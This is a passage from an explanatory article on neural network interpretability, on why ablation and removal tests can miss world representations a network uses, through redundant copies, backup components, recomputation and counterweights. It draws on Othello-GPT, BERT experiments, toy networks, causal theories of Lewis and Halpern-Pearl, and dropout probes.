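# Redundant encodings and self-repair: when removing a world representation a network uses changes nothing

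## What is a removal test, and what should it show about a world representation?

A removal test is meant to check whether a trained neural network uses a piece of information found in its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output). An experimenter locates the information, deletes it while the network runs, and observes the output. If the output gets worse, the network was presumably using the information. If the output doesn't change, the natural interpretation is that the network contained the information but did not use it.

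One thing researchers look for in this way is a world representation, which is a network's internal record of the world state. The world state is the set of facts about the situation behind a sequence, such as which disc lies on each square of a board. These records matter to a long-running dispute over whether a network trained to predict the next word only memorises surface statistics or builds a model of the process behind the text. A record that the network never uses would be poor evidence for such a model, so it is important to test whether the network uses it.

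### The network and the game

Most of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (pieces of words or, in a game, moves) and gives every possible next token a score, its logit. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and two kinds of component write to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, in most language models only earlier ones. MLPs, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at a single position. Both add their output to the stream and overwrite nothing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, accordingly write the stream z after layer l as

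z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(l) that of its MLP. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before a final matrix turns it into logits. Because of the addition, whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless something cancels it. Because of the normalisation, taking away one large contribution also changes how much the remaining ones count.

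The running example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game. The legal moves depend on the colours now on the board, which the list of past moves does not include.

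Othello-GPT has 8 layers, 8 attention heads in each, a residual stream of 512 numbers and about 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. It started from random weights and was trained only to continue lists of legal moves, with no rules and no picture of the board. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal play and another on roughly 140,000 championship games, less a fifth held back for validation. The random-play version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorisation does not explain the low error rate, which was still only 0.02% when the researchers left out of the training data every game that opened on the square C5,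 a quarter of the game tree.

### Decodable does not mean used

Li and colleagues trained probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, only a little better than the 27% to 29% they reached on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer did far better, with 1.7% error at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

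That left open whether a probe with so much capacity had computed the board itself. Nanda and colleagues largely answered this in 2023. They found, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, that a linear probe suffices once the labels are "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing, since here it was present in a form the earlier linear probes did not fit.

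A successful probe has a different limit. It shows that someone can recover the information from the activations, and leaves open whether the network ever does. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the point with a network small enough to check by hand. Three integers i, j and k go in, and their sum comes out. The hidden layer has three units:

h₁ = i + j  h₂ = i + j + k  h₃ = k

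and the output is 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃. For the input (1, 2, 3) the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on h₁ recovers i + j without error, and a probe on h₃ recovers k without error. Yet the output weights for both units are zero.

The example is plausible, since a person adding three numbers might well add i and j first and then add k. Someone who suspected that the network does the same would search for i + j and for k, find both, and conclude that it does. Deleting them corrects the mistake, because the output stays at 6 when h₁ or h₃ is set to 0 but drops to 0 when h₂ is set to 0. In this network, an unchanged output correctly shows that the network doesn't use the deleted value.

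Trained networks show the same gap. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 12-layer language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed it for the logical relation between the two sentences' object phrases. They could decode that relation at nearly every location they tried. But when they swapped in activations from other inputs, they found that only a few locations held the relation in a way that affected the answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a transformer that extracts digits of numbers in different bases, where some candidate intermediate quantities were highly decodable even before training.

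Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that a network can use information only if it is decodable, because a later layer cannot exploit information that the activations lack. This must be right in principle, but in practice a probe may miss the information if it doesn't suit the encoding. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects, in which swapping certain middle-layer activations flipped the answer although probes recovered little about the count from them.

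### How the test works

Lasri and colleagues set out a version of the removal test that carries over well to board games.

1. Choose a task that requires the property and that the network performs well. Theirs was agreement between subject and verb: in "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go", and for that it needs the number of "boy".
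2. Train a probe for the property on the activations at some layer. If no probe succeeds, there is nothing to remove.
3. Run the network again and replace those activations with a version from which the property is missing.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare performance on the task with and without the removal.

In Othello-GPT, the task is predicting legal moves and the property is the colour of a disc. If the network relies on the record that the probe found, removing the record for one square should worsen its predictions for moves whose legality depends on that square, and leave its predictions for other moves mostly unchanged.

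The choice of task does more work than it seems to. A network that succeeds at a task which truly requires the property must be getting the property from somewhere. If a removal then has no effect, the most it can show is that the network does without this particular encoding. Lasri and colleagues mark the difference by calling an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. (For Othello the premise is a little weaker, since a network might conceivably get by on shortcuts that stand in for parts of the board.)

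The result of a removal test also depends on how performance is measured. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes, zeroing one of the network's two internal streams at every step barely changed single-token accuracy but cut the rate of valid paths by 32.5%.

### What to put in place of the information

A network cannot run with a value missing, so every removal is a replacement. Ablation means replacing an activation, a component or a direction with an uninformative value, which can be chosen in several ways.

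- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation gives it the value it had on another input drawn at random. The experimenter repeats this with many inputs and averages the effects.
- Projection takes out one direction and keeps the rest of the vector.

The first three wipe out everything a component carries, whereas projection aims at a single property. If a linear probe separates singular from plural along the direction θ, multiplying the activation by

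P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

deletes its component along θ, and that probe can no longer tell the two apart. A newly trained probe may still find another direction that works, so the experimenter repeats the procedure until linear probes fail. Elazar and colleagues built the method known as amnesic probing on this procedure in 2021. They found, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result, that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the property matters for the task.

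None of these values is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and a component may never output anything close to it in normal operation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the network needed. It can also "spoof" later layers, by making the input look like a different one or by producing a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only damage from deletion is evidence that the network uses what was removed.

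To estimate the share of each, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that hurts performance least, reasoning that any further loss under another method must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Most of the apparent importance of a typical component came from the replacement value. For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation.

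### Removing and editing

An edit changes an encoded property to a different definite value. In Othello-GPT, an experimenter might switch the record for square E6 from white to black and check whether the predicted moves suit the altered board. Li and colleagues did this by adjusting the activation step by step until their probe reported the new board. *MetaOthello* (2026) uses a simpler recipe, adding the probe's weight vector w for the desired state, multiplied by a strength γ, to the activation at each layer:

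h → h + γw

Erasing a disc in this way is still an edit, because "empty" is one of the three definite states a square can have. A removal should leave the later layers with no information about the square, and no real board corresponds to that.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, suspect that removals perform poorly in their measurements because of this lack of any real counterpart. They used separately trained probes to score interventions on BERT for completeness (how thoroughly the intervention transforms the targeted property) and selectivity (how little it disturbs other properties). In the final layer, two removal methods based on projection reached a completeness of only about 0.3 out of 1, while an edit that used the same classifiers as one of them reached 1.0. The probes used for scoring had not been trained on activations with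 the property missing, which may have lowered the removal scores. Even so, an experimenter cannot assume that a removal procedure has removed the information.

Resample ablation falls between removing a representation and editing it, because each run inserts a definite value from some other input and only the average over many runs is uninformative.

### Direct and total effect

When an experimenter ablates a component and lets everything after it respond, the resulting change in the output is the total effect. Let Y be the output of interest, say the logit of one move, let u be the input, and let do(Z = z′) stand for forcing component Z to take the value z′. McGrath and colleagues define

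total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u)

The direct effect is the part of this influence that passes through no later component. To measure it, the experimenter forces Z to z′ and holds all other components M at the values m(u) that they had in the intact run:

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u)

Suppose an attention head contributes 3 to a logit of 10. Zeroing the head while everything else stays fixed lowers the logit to 7, a direct effect of −3 (ignoring the change in normalisation). If a later MLP then contributes 2 more because the residual stream has changed, the logit ends at 9 and the total effect is −1. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the final prediction, because its information has to pass through a later attention head first.

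McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation also deprives later components of their input. An ordinary removal test measures only the total effect.

### Four possible outcomes

The network either uses the representation or does not, and the output either changes or stays the same.

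| | Output changes | Output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Representation used | Use correctly detected | False negative |
| Representation unused | False positive | Disuse correctly detected |

False positives come from spoofing and from damage to neighbouring information. The usual precaution is to remove random directions too and check whether that does as much harm. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* made this comparison and concluded that the directions its probes had found carried the puzzle's variables but had no special causal role. This control works well against false positives, but it doesn't prevent false negatives. If something else in the network compensates for the loss, removing a direction the network uses will appear to do no more harm than removing a random one.

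The opposite error, a false negative, is to conclude that a representation is unused when the network uses it. This can happen because the network holds a second copy, because a later layer recomputes the lost information, or because other components offset the loss.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) may contain a recent example of a removal test giving a false negative. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket means finding the opening bracket it matches. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Ablating the depth directions in the residual stream did not reduce accuracy, while blocking the one attention link from the closing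 bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the model encodes depth without using it for prediction. But when they intervened on the queries and keys, the vectors from which an attention head computes where to attend, they found that the depth and distance directions in those vectors helped steer attention to the right bracket. If that second result is sound, the network was using the encoded depth in some way, and the unchanged accuracy was a false negative.

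## How can a network use a representation and yet give the same output without it?

The removal test wrongly assumes that if a network uses a representation, its output will be worse without it. This sounds almost like a definition of use, but a network with just three hidden units is enough to show why it is false.

### A network with a spare unit

Let s be a single fact about the world state, say whether the disc on E6 belongs to the player about to move, with s = 1 if it does and s = 0 if it doesn't. The input does not state s. The network has to work it out, as Othello-GPT has to work out the colours from the list of moves. Three hidden units, a, b and u, feed the output y:

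y = 1 if a + b + 0·u ≥ 1, and otherwise y = 0

Units a and u are in the first layer, and both copy s. The output weight on u is zero, so the network does not use u, just as the adding network of Geiger and colleagues did not use its units h₁ and h₃. Unit b is the spare, and it has three versions.

- In the copy version, b sits in the first layer beside a and also copies s.
- In the backup version, b sits in a later layer, works out s from the input and subtracts a, so that b = max(0, s − a). It is off while a is on, and it switches on when a is missing.
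- In the recomputation version, b sits in a later layer and works out s from the input again, whether or not a is there.

With nothing removed, all three versions give y = s. Removing a unit means setting it to 0. (In units this simple, 0 also means "the fact does not hold", so removing and editing can't be told apart in the toy network, but this doesn't matter here.) The table shows results for an input with s = 1. Each entry gives the sum a + b and then the output.

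| Removed | Copy version | Backup version | Recomputation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 | 2, y = 1 |
| a | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 |
| b | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 |
| u | 2, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 | 2, y = 1 |
| a and u | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 |
| b and u | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 |
| a and b | 0, y = 0 | 0, y = 0 | 0, y = 0 |
| every first-layer copy of s | 0, y = 0 | 1, y = 1 | 1, y = 1 |

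Removing any single unit leaves y at 1 in every version, so an experimenter who looked only at y would have no reason to treat a and b differently from u, even though the output formula includes a and b but not u. Removing units in pairs shows the difference, because y falls to 0 when a and b are both removed but stays at 1 when u is removed with either of them.

Recording the sum instead of y helps in the copy version, because removing a or b lowers the sum from 2 to 1, while removing u leaves it unchanged. It doesn't help in the backup version, where the sum stays at 1 whichever single unit is removed, because b switches on when a is missing. Removing a therefore changes the sum no more than removing u does, even though a alone produces the output in the intact network.

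The copy and recomputation versions match in every row but the last, where the experimenter removes all information about s from the first layer. This removes both copies in the copy version, but only the first in the recomputation version, because the second has not been computed yet.

### Causes that make no difference

Philosophers have debated the same puzzle for decades, because a popular account of causation has the same form as the removal test. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) defined an event e as causally dependent on an event c if both happened and e would not have happened without c. He held that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

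His reason was preemption, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates with two assassins. Both take aim at a dictator, but B sees A pull her trigger and doesn't fire. Without A, B would have fired and the dictator would still have died, so the death does not depend on A's taking aim. Yet A clearly killed him. Lewis calls something in B's position a "preempted potential cause". The backup version of the toy network has the same structure, with a in A's role and b in B's.

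In the copy version, both units are active at once. This is like two bullets hitting a victim at the same moment, each of them fatal, which philosophers call symmetrical overdetermination. Lewis left such cases aside in 1973 because he had no firm opinion about them. In his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), he defined redundant causes in a way that fits the copy version exactly: c₁, c₂ and e all occur, either c₁ or c₂ alone would have been followed by e, and if neither had occurred, e would not have occurred.

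To deal with preemption, Lewis defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before it. The bullet in mid-air depends on A, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then B has given up his chance to fire. In the toy network, a's contribution on its way to the output corresponds to the bullet. If an experimenter cuts only the connection from a to the output and leaves b's input from a intact, b stays off and y drops to 0.

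Lewis's chains do not help with the copy version, where cutting a's connection still leaves b. They also count too many things as causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells a counterexample from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the survival, even though the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved.

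Not everyone accepts that preemption refutes the simple test. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Northcott (2021) for the view that one can still equate causation with dependence. This view would be hard to accept for someone interpreting a network, because it would mean that nothing in the hidden layers caused the output in the backup version.

### Holding other variables fixed

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) still require a cause to make a difference, but it may do so only under a contingency that didn't actually occur. In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match would burn it down, so removing just one would not prevent the fire. If the second match is set to "not lit", however, the fire depends on the first. Halpern and Pearl say that this step reveals a "latent dependence".

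The definition describes a situation by variables and by equations that fix each variable's value from the others. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both hold in the actual situation.
2. There is a set W of other variables, some values w for them and an alternative value x′ for X, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at w makes φ false.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no part of it meets the first two conditions on its own.

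If the definition allows any values w, far too much counts as a cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the case of a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. In fact A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. The original 2001 definition counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. An experimenter who sets other components to arbitrary values can make the same mistake, since many components will matter under some setting of the others, however remote from normal operation.

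Halpern and Pearl's journal version therefore also requires φ to remain true when one leaves X at x and sets any of the variables in W to their values in w, even if one also fixes some of the remaining variables at their actual values. Halpern's later, simpler version allows w to contain only the values that the variables in W actually had, so one may hold other variables at their actual values but not change them.

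Applied to the backup version of the toy network, freezing is all it takes. On a run with s = 1, b is actually 0. Hold it at 0, set a to 0, and y becomes 0. So a is a cause of the output. The unit b is not, because changing its value leaves y at 1 under every contingency. This is Halpern's own treatment of a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock hits only if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, which is the rule for b with different names. (Strictly, b corresponds to Billy's rock hitting the bottle, an event that never happens. His throw corresponds to b's standing access to s.)

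McGrath and colleagues use the same freezing to measure the direct effect. In the backup version, the direct effect of removing a is to lower y from 1 to 0, but the total effect is zero.

Freezing b does not help in the copy version, because b is actually 1 and holding it there keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to a. Halpern's stricter definition therefore counts a and b together as the cause, and each alone as only part of it. The older definitions let the experimenter set b to 0, so they count each as a cause in its own right. All of the definitions exclude u, which makes no difference under any contingency. Their third condition prevents u from being included alongside a and b. Halpern and Pearl use the same condition to remove the sneeze from "lighting a match and sneezing caused the fire".

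Halpern also shows that anything whose removal changes the outcome by itself counts as a cause under all the versions. So if removing a representation changes the output, and spoofing isn't the reason, the representation is a cause on any of these theories. The theories differ from the test only when removal changes nothing.

### How finely one measures the output

In the copy version, the sum contains information that y does not. Lewis raised the same problem in the *Postscripts* with an imaginary neuron that fires more vigorously when two others stimulate it than when only one does. If the vigorous firing counts as a different event from the feeble one, it depends on both stimulating neurons and neither is redundant. If they count as the same event, each is redundant. Lewis thought no fact settled which description is right.

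An experimenter can at least choose the finer description. Suppose that each of two copies adds 5 to the logit of the correct answer in a two-way choice, while the other answer's logit stays at 0. The probability of the correct answer is then

with both copies: 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.99995

with one copy: 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.993

with neither: 1 / (1 + e⁰) = 0.5

Removing one copy halves the logit, but the probability falls by only about 0.7 percentage points and accuracy does not change. A study would therefore show a large effect if it reported logits but none if it reported accuracy. The difference between the two measures could be considerable for Othello-GPT, because the network's top prediction remains legal as long as some legal move has a higher logit than every illegal one.

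### The argument applied to trained networks

Mueller argues that most research on how neural networks work internally takes the simple test for granted and therefore systematically misses causes. Simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but he expects them to be common in networks because a single layer contains many neurons, some of which probably have similar effects. He cites work that found redundancy in pretrained language models even for something as abstract as grammatical agreement, and notes that engineers can prune many models without much loss of performance.

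His main illustration has two neurons that both increase the activation of a third. If the third neuron's activation levels off, either input neuron alone can bring it close to its maximum, so removing one barely changes it. The two input neurons can have different functions. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, with both feeding a neuron that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions where the two kinds of term always appear together, either neuron would look dispensable. A more varied set of questions would show the difference between them.

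Mueller cites two findings as examples of preemption. Backup heads are attention heads in a language model that take over when an experimenter ablates the heads that normally do a task. In the Hydra effect, named by McGrath and colleagues, later layers make up for an ablated one. Mueller says that in such cases a simple ablation will find the component that normally acts and miss only its backup. This holds if the backup is partial. If b in the toy network reached only 0.7 when a was missing, removing a would lower the sum from 1 to 0.7, and an experimenter could notice the drop. With a full backup, as in the table, a simple ablation misses a as well.

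The evidence for overdetermination is weaker, as Mueller says. When he wrote, nobody had shown that a large language model contains components whose effect is the same whether some or all of them are active. He notes that when several causes in a network produce the same effect, they usually add up, so each makes a measurable contribution. If so, the copy version of the toy network would be an extreme that trained networks approach only where something saturates or where the experimenter measures coarsely.

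Mueller argues that the causes removal tests miss may not be random, in response to the possible reply that missing a few is acceptable when there are so many components to search. Networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and removal tests would then miss those kinds more often. If world states are among them, the tests would underestimate the representations in dispute. He also grants the reply that networks are continuous, so that causes in them come in degrees instead of being present or absent, but he observes that researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which makes the results binary again.

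An analysis can also miss a component because the component's effect fades before it reaches the output. Marks and colleagues had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, predicts "4" after a numbered list that runs from 1 to 3. Their diagram included a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a series, but did not show what drives that feature. Mueller looked for what drives the feature instead of the final prediction, and found a chain of detectors, first for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He offers this as an anecdote about one feature, but it shows how an analysis that measures only effects on the output can miss a step in building a representation.

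As a remedy, Mueller proposes supplementing ablation with the opposite intervention, forcing a component on when it would normally be off. In the toy network with s = 0, forcing b to 1 turns the output on in every version, and forcing u to 1 does nothing. Mueller also recommends searching over sets of components, using a greedy search because trying every combination is impossible. He also suggests building toy models with overdetermination and preemption, on which researchers could develop better methods.

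He wrote mainly with individual neurons, attention heads and the circuits they form in mind. He leaves open how far the argument applies to methods that erase a concept from a whole layer, as amnesic probing does. If such a method erases thoroughly, it removes the copies within that layer, but it can still miss a copy that reaches the output by another route, unless all information about the concept has to pass through that layer at that point.

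### Four routes to a false negative

The three versions of the toy network correspond to three ways a network can use a representation and still give the same output without it. A fourth way involves no spare.

- Redundant encoding: the same information sits in more than one set of activations, and the removal reaches only some of them.
- Backup component: another component that matters little in the intact network has a larger effect once the usual one is gone.
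- Recomputation: a later layer derives the information again from sources that the removal did not touch.
- Counterweight: a later component already opposes the earlier one in the intact network, and its opposition falls away when an experimenter ablates the earlier one.

Halpern gives an example that resembles the counterweight. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The antidote neutralises the poison and the man survives, but he would also have survived without the antidote, because the assassin would not have added the poison. Halpern's definition still counts the antidote as a cause of his survival, because he would die if the antidote were removed and the poison kept. Halpern is not quite happy with that verdict and would temper it by considering how normal that imagined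 situation is. There is less reason to hesitate with a network, since the earlier component does push the output in one direction and the later one pushes it back.

A counterweight makes the effect of a removal small, but the effect is zero only if the counterweight's opposition is exactly as strong as the representation's contribution. After the removal, a network with a second copy, a backup or a recomputation still has access to the fact, whereas a network with only a counterweight may have lost it. The output still looks nearly normal because the contribution and the opposition to it have disappeared together.

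Backup components and counterweights are forms of self-repair, because later components change when an earlier one is removed. Redundant encoding and recomputation that runs on every input are not self-repair, because nothing in the network changes in response to the removal. In the copy version, for example, b is 1 both before and after it. The routes can also occur together. In the backup version, b gets information about s from the input, and the absence of a switches it on.

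### Three meanings of "used"

Much of the confusion about these cases comes from the word "used", which can express three different claims about a representation:

- It contributed to the output on this run.
- The output needed it, so that without it the output would have been different.
- It would contribute if another representation were lost.

The toy network shows that they come apart.

| Unit | Contributed on this run | Output needed it | Would contribute if the other were lost |
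|---|---|---|---|
| a or b, copy version | yes | no | yes |
| a, backup version | yes | no | yes |
| b, backup version | no | no | yes |
| u, any version | no | no | no |

A removal test checks whether the output needs a representation. In this table the answer is "no" in every row, so single removals cannot tell the units apart. A "yes" would have shown that the representation contributed to the output, but a "no" doesn't settle either of the other two columns. Experimenters also usually average over many runs, which can hide the effect of removing a representation that only a few unusual positions depend on.

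Halpern and Pearl draw a related distinction between asking, after the fact, whether X = x caused Y = y in a given scenario and asking in advance whether X could cause changes in Y. Contribution is a question of the first kind, about what happened on a run. Whether b would take over is a question of the second kind, and we can't answer it from records of b's activity on intact runs. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it, but the term doesn't specify which of the three claims is meant, because in the backup version the network clearly relies on a in one sense and can clearly do without it in another.

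Philosophers who ask what makes an internal state a representation face the same ambiguity. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers four conditions that are together sufficient. The state carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The last condition is there because a state can easily carry information that isn't used. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but a walker doesn't use that information to find the way.

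Unit u resembles the ink, since it carries information about s that has no bearing on the output. The backup version of b is stranger. Yetman measures the information that X and Y carry about each other as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is what remains of it once one knows Y. If s is 1 on half of all inputs, u carries one full bit about s. But b is 0 on every intact run, whatever s is, so H(b) = 0 and b carries no information about s at all. A probe would read s from the unit that the network ignores and find nothing in the unit that can take over. A search that begins with a probe, as most tests of world representations do, would not even put b on the list of things to remove.

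Yetman expects that testing whether a system can exploit a piece of information will in practice involve altering the state and checking whether behaviour changes to match. In the copy version, this test fails for both a and b if the experimenter sets one unit at a time to 0. Taken at face value, that result would mean the network has no usable representation of s, even though it reports s correctly on every input.

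## Can a test remove one copy while the network reads another?

In the copy version of the toy network, the output uses both copies of a fact, so removing either one leaves the output intact. A network could also hold two copies and read only one. Removing that copy would ruin the output, while removing the other would change nothing. Experimenters usually use a probe to find what to remove, and the probe may find the copy the network doesn't read.

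### A probe on the wrong copy

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, describe how this produces a false negative. Their subject is syntax, but the argument applies to any property. Split a network at some layer, so that the first part turns the input into an embedding z (the activations for one token at that layer) and the second part computes the output from z. Suppose that z contains the property s twice:

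z = (s, s)

The second part of the network reads only the first copy. A probe can predict s perfectly by reading only the second. The experimenter now edits z so that the probe reports a different value s′. To do this, one computes the probe's loss L, which measures how far the probe's reading p(z) is from s′, and moves z in small steps of size δ that reduce the loss:

z → z − δ ∇L(p(z), s′)

The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each number in z. The probe ignores the first copy, so the gradient there is zero and only the second copy changes. If s was 1 and s′ is 0, the embedding becomes (1, 0). The probe then outputs 0, but the rest of the network still reads 1, so the network's output stays the same.

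Removal can go wrong in the same way. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) takes a two-number embedding like this one and projects out the number that the probe reads. The network's accuracy collapses if the network reads that number too, but doesn't change if it reads the other one. In both cases a newly trained probe can still recover the property, so neither result shows how the network performs when the embedding no longer encodes it.

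Exact copies keep the example simple but make probes look slightly worse than they are, because a linear probe with the usual penalty on large weights would split its weight evenly between the copies. In a trained network, however, copies are likely to differ in size and noise, and the one that is easiest for a probe to read may not be the one that later layers read.

### Dropout probes

Tucker and colleagues' solution is to make the probe read every copy. They first considered training many probes, each on a different subset of the embedding's numbers, which together would have to use everything informative. A single probe with a dropout layer approximates this:

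1. Put a dropout layer in front of the probe. For each training batch, it sets a random fraction α of the embedding's numbers to zero.
2. Train the probe to predict the property from the numbers that remain.
3. Switch dropout off and edit the embedding by gradient descent, as before, until the probe's loss for the new value is low enough.
4. Pass the edited embedding through the remaining layers and compare the output with the original.

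With α = 0.4, a probe that reads only one of two copies loses its sole source in 40% of batches. A probe that can read either loses both in only 16%. For a linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ on the two copies, one can write the advantage down exactly. If s = 1 and the layer scales up the surviving numbers by 1/(1 − α), as is standard, the expected squared error is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + (α / (1 − α)) · (w₁² + w₂²)

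Without dropout, the second term vanishes, so the weights (0, 1) are as good as (½, ½). With dropout at α = 0.4, the second term is 0.67 for (0, 1) but only 0.33 for (½, ½). Dropout therefore pushes the probe towards using both copies, so the gradient reaches both and the edit changes both.

### Evidence that embeddings hold information twice

To find out whether trained networks contain such copies, Tucker and colleagues took embeddings from the fourth layer of three versions of BERT and split each embedding's 768 numbers into a first and a second half. They then estimated how much information each half carries about a word's depth in the sentence's parse tree. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A companion paper on artificial agents, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, defines redundancy as the amount by which the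 halves together exceed the whole:

R = I(S, Z₁) + I(S, Z₂) − I(S, Z)

Here S is the property, Z the whole embedding, and Z₁ and Z₂ its halves. The last column applies this formula to the BERT estimates.

| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuned for question answering | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Fine-tuned for inference between sentences | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

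In the question-answering model, either half carries almost everything that the whole embedding carries about depth.

These figures come from a neural network trained to maximise a lower bound on the mutual information, so the true values may be higher. If the estimate for the whole embedding were much too low, R would be too high. That can't explain the result here. For R to be zero in the question-answering model, the whole embedding would have to carry 5.5 nats about depth, which is only possible if words occur at 245 or more different depths. Real parse trees are nowhere near that deep. (This assumes that the estimates really are lower bounds, which can fail if the estimating network overfits its 5,000 training examples.)

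More seriously, R doesn't distinguish two copies from one copy spread over many numbers. Suppose a network writes s along a single direction that has equal components on all 768 numbers. Each half then carries s in full and R is as large as it can be, yet projecting out that one direction would remove s completely. Even the pair (s, s) lies along a single direction, (1, 1), and projecting it out deletes both copies. The number of copies therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates. For a removal test, that number matters less than whether the directions the probe reads cover the ones that later layers read.

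R can also miss copies, because information that exists only in the combination of the two halves lowers R. And R doesn't measure whether a network uses the copies. The model fine-tuned for inference between sentences has an R of 2.2 nats, but Tucker and colleagues found no sign that it uses syntax.

### A negative result reversed

In 2021, Tucker, Qian and Levy edited the syntax encoded in BERT's embeddings. The edits changed the original model's predictions but not those of a version fine-tuned for question answering, which suggested that the fine-tuned model encoded syntax without using it.

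In 2022, Tucker and colleagues repeated the test with dropout probes, on ambiguous prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The answer should begin with the men if the speaker saw both groups, and should be the women if the speaker saw only the men. They edited the embeddings towards each reading and measured the difference between the resulting answers. The effect was noisy or small with ordinary probes, but larger and more stable with α = 0.4. For probes of parse depth, every dropout rate above zero produced a larger effect than no dropout, in all three sets of prompts.

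Better parsing doesn't explain this, since dropout made the probes slightly worse at predicting syntax. General damage to the embedding is also unlikely to explain it, because damage should have much the same effect whichever reading the edit favours. Redundancy may not be the only reason for the earlier null result, though. When Tucker and colleagues trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data instead of 30, one type of probe produced a small effect even without dropout. The effect shrank when they went back to 30 passes, so undertraining probably explains part of the original false negative.

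Dropout did not reverse the negative result for the two models trained on inference between sentences. No edit shifted their predicted probabilities by more than one percentage point. But both models answered "entailment" to every ambiguous prompt, with or without an edit. Giving the same answer every time doesn't require syntax, so the experiment fails the first condition of a removal test. These models may or may not use syntax on other inputs.

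### Copies of a world state

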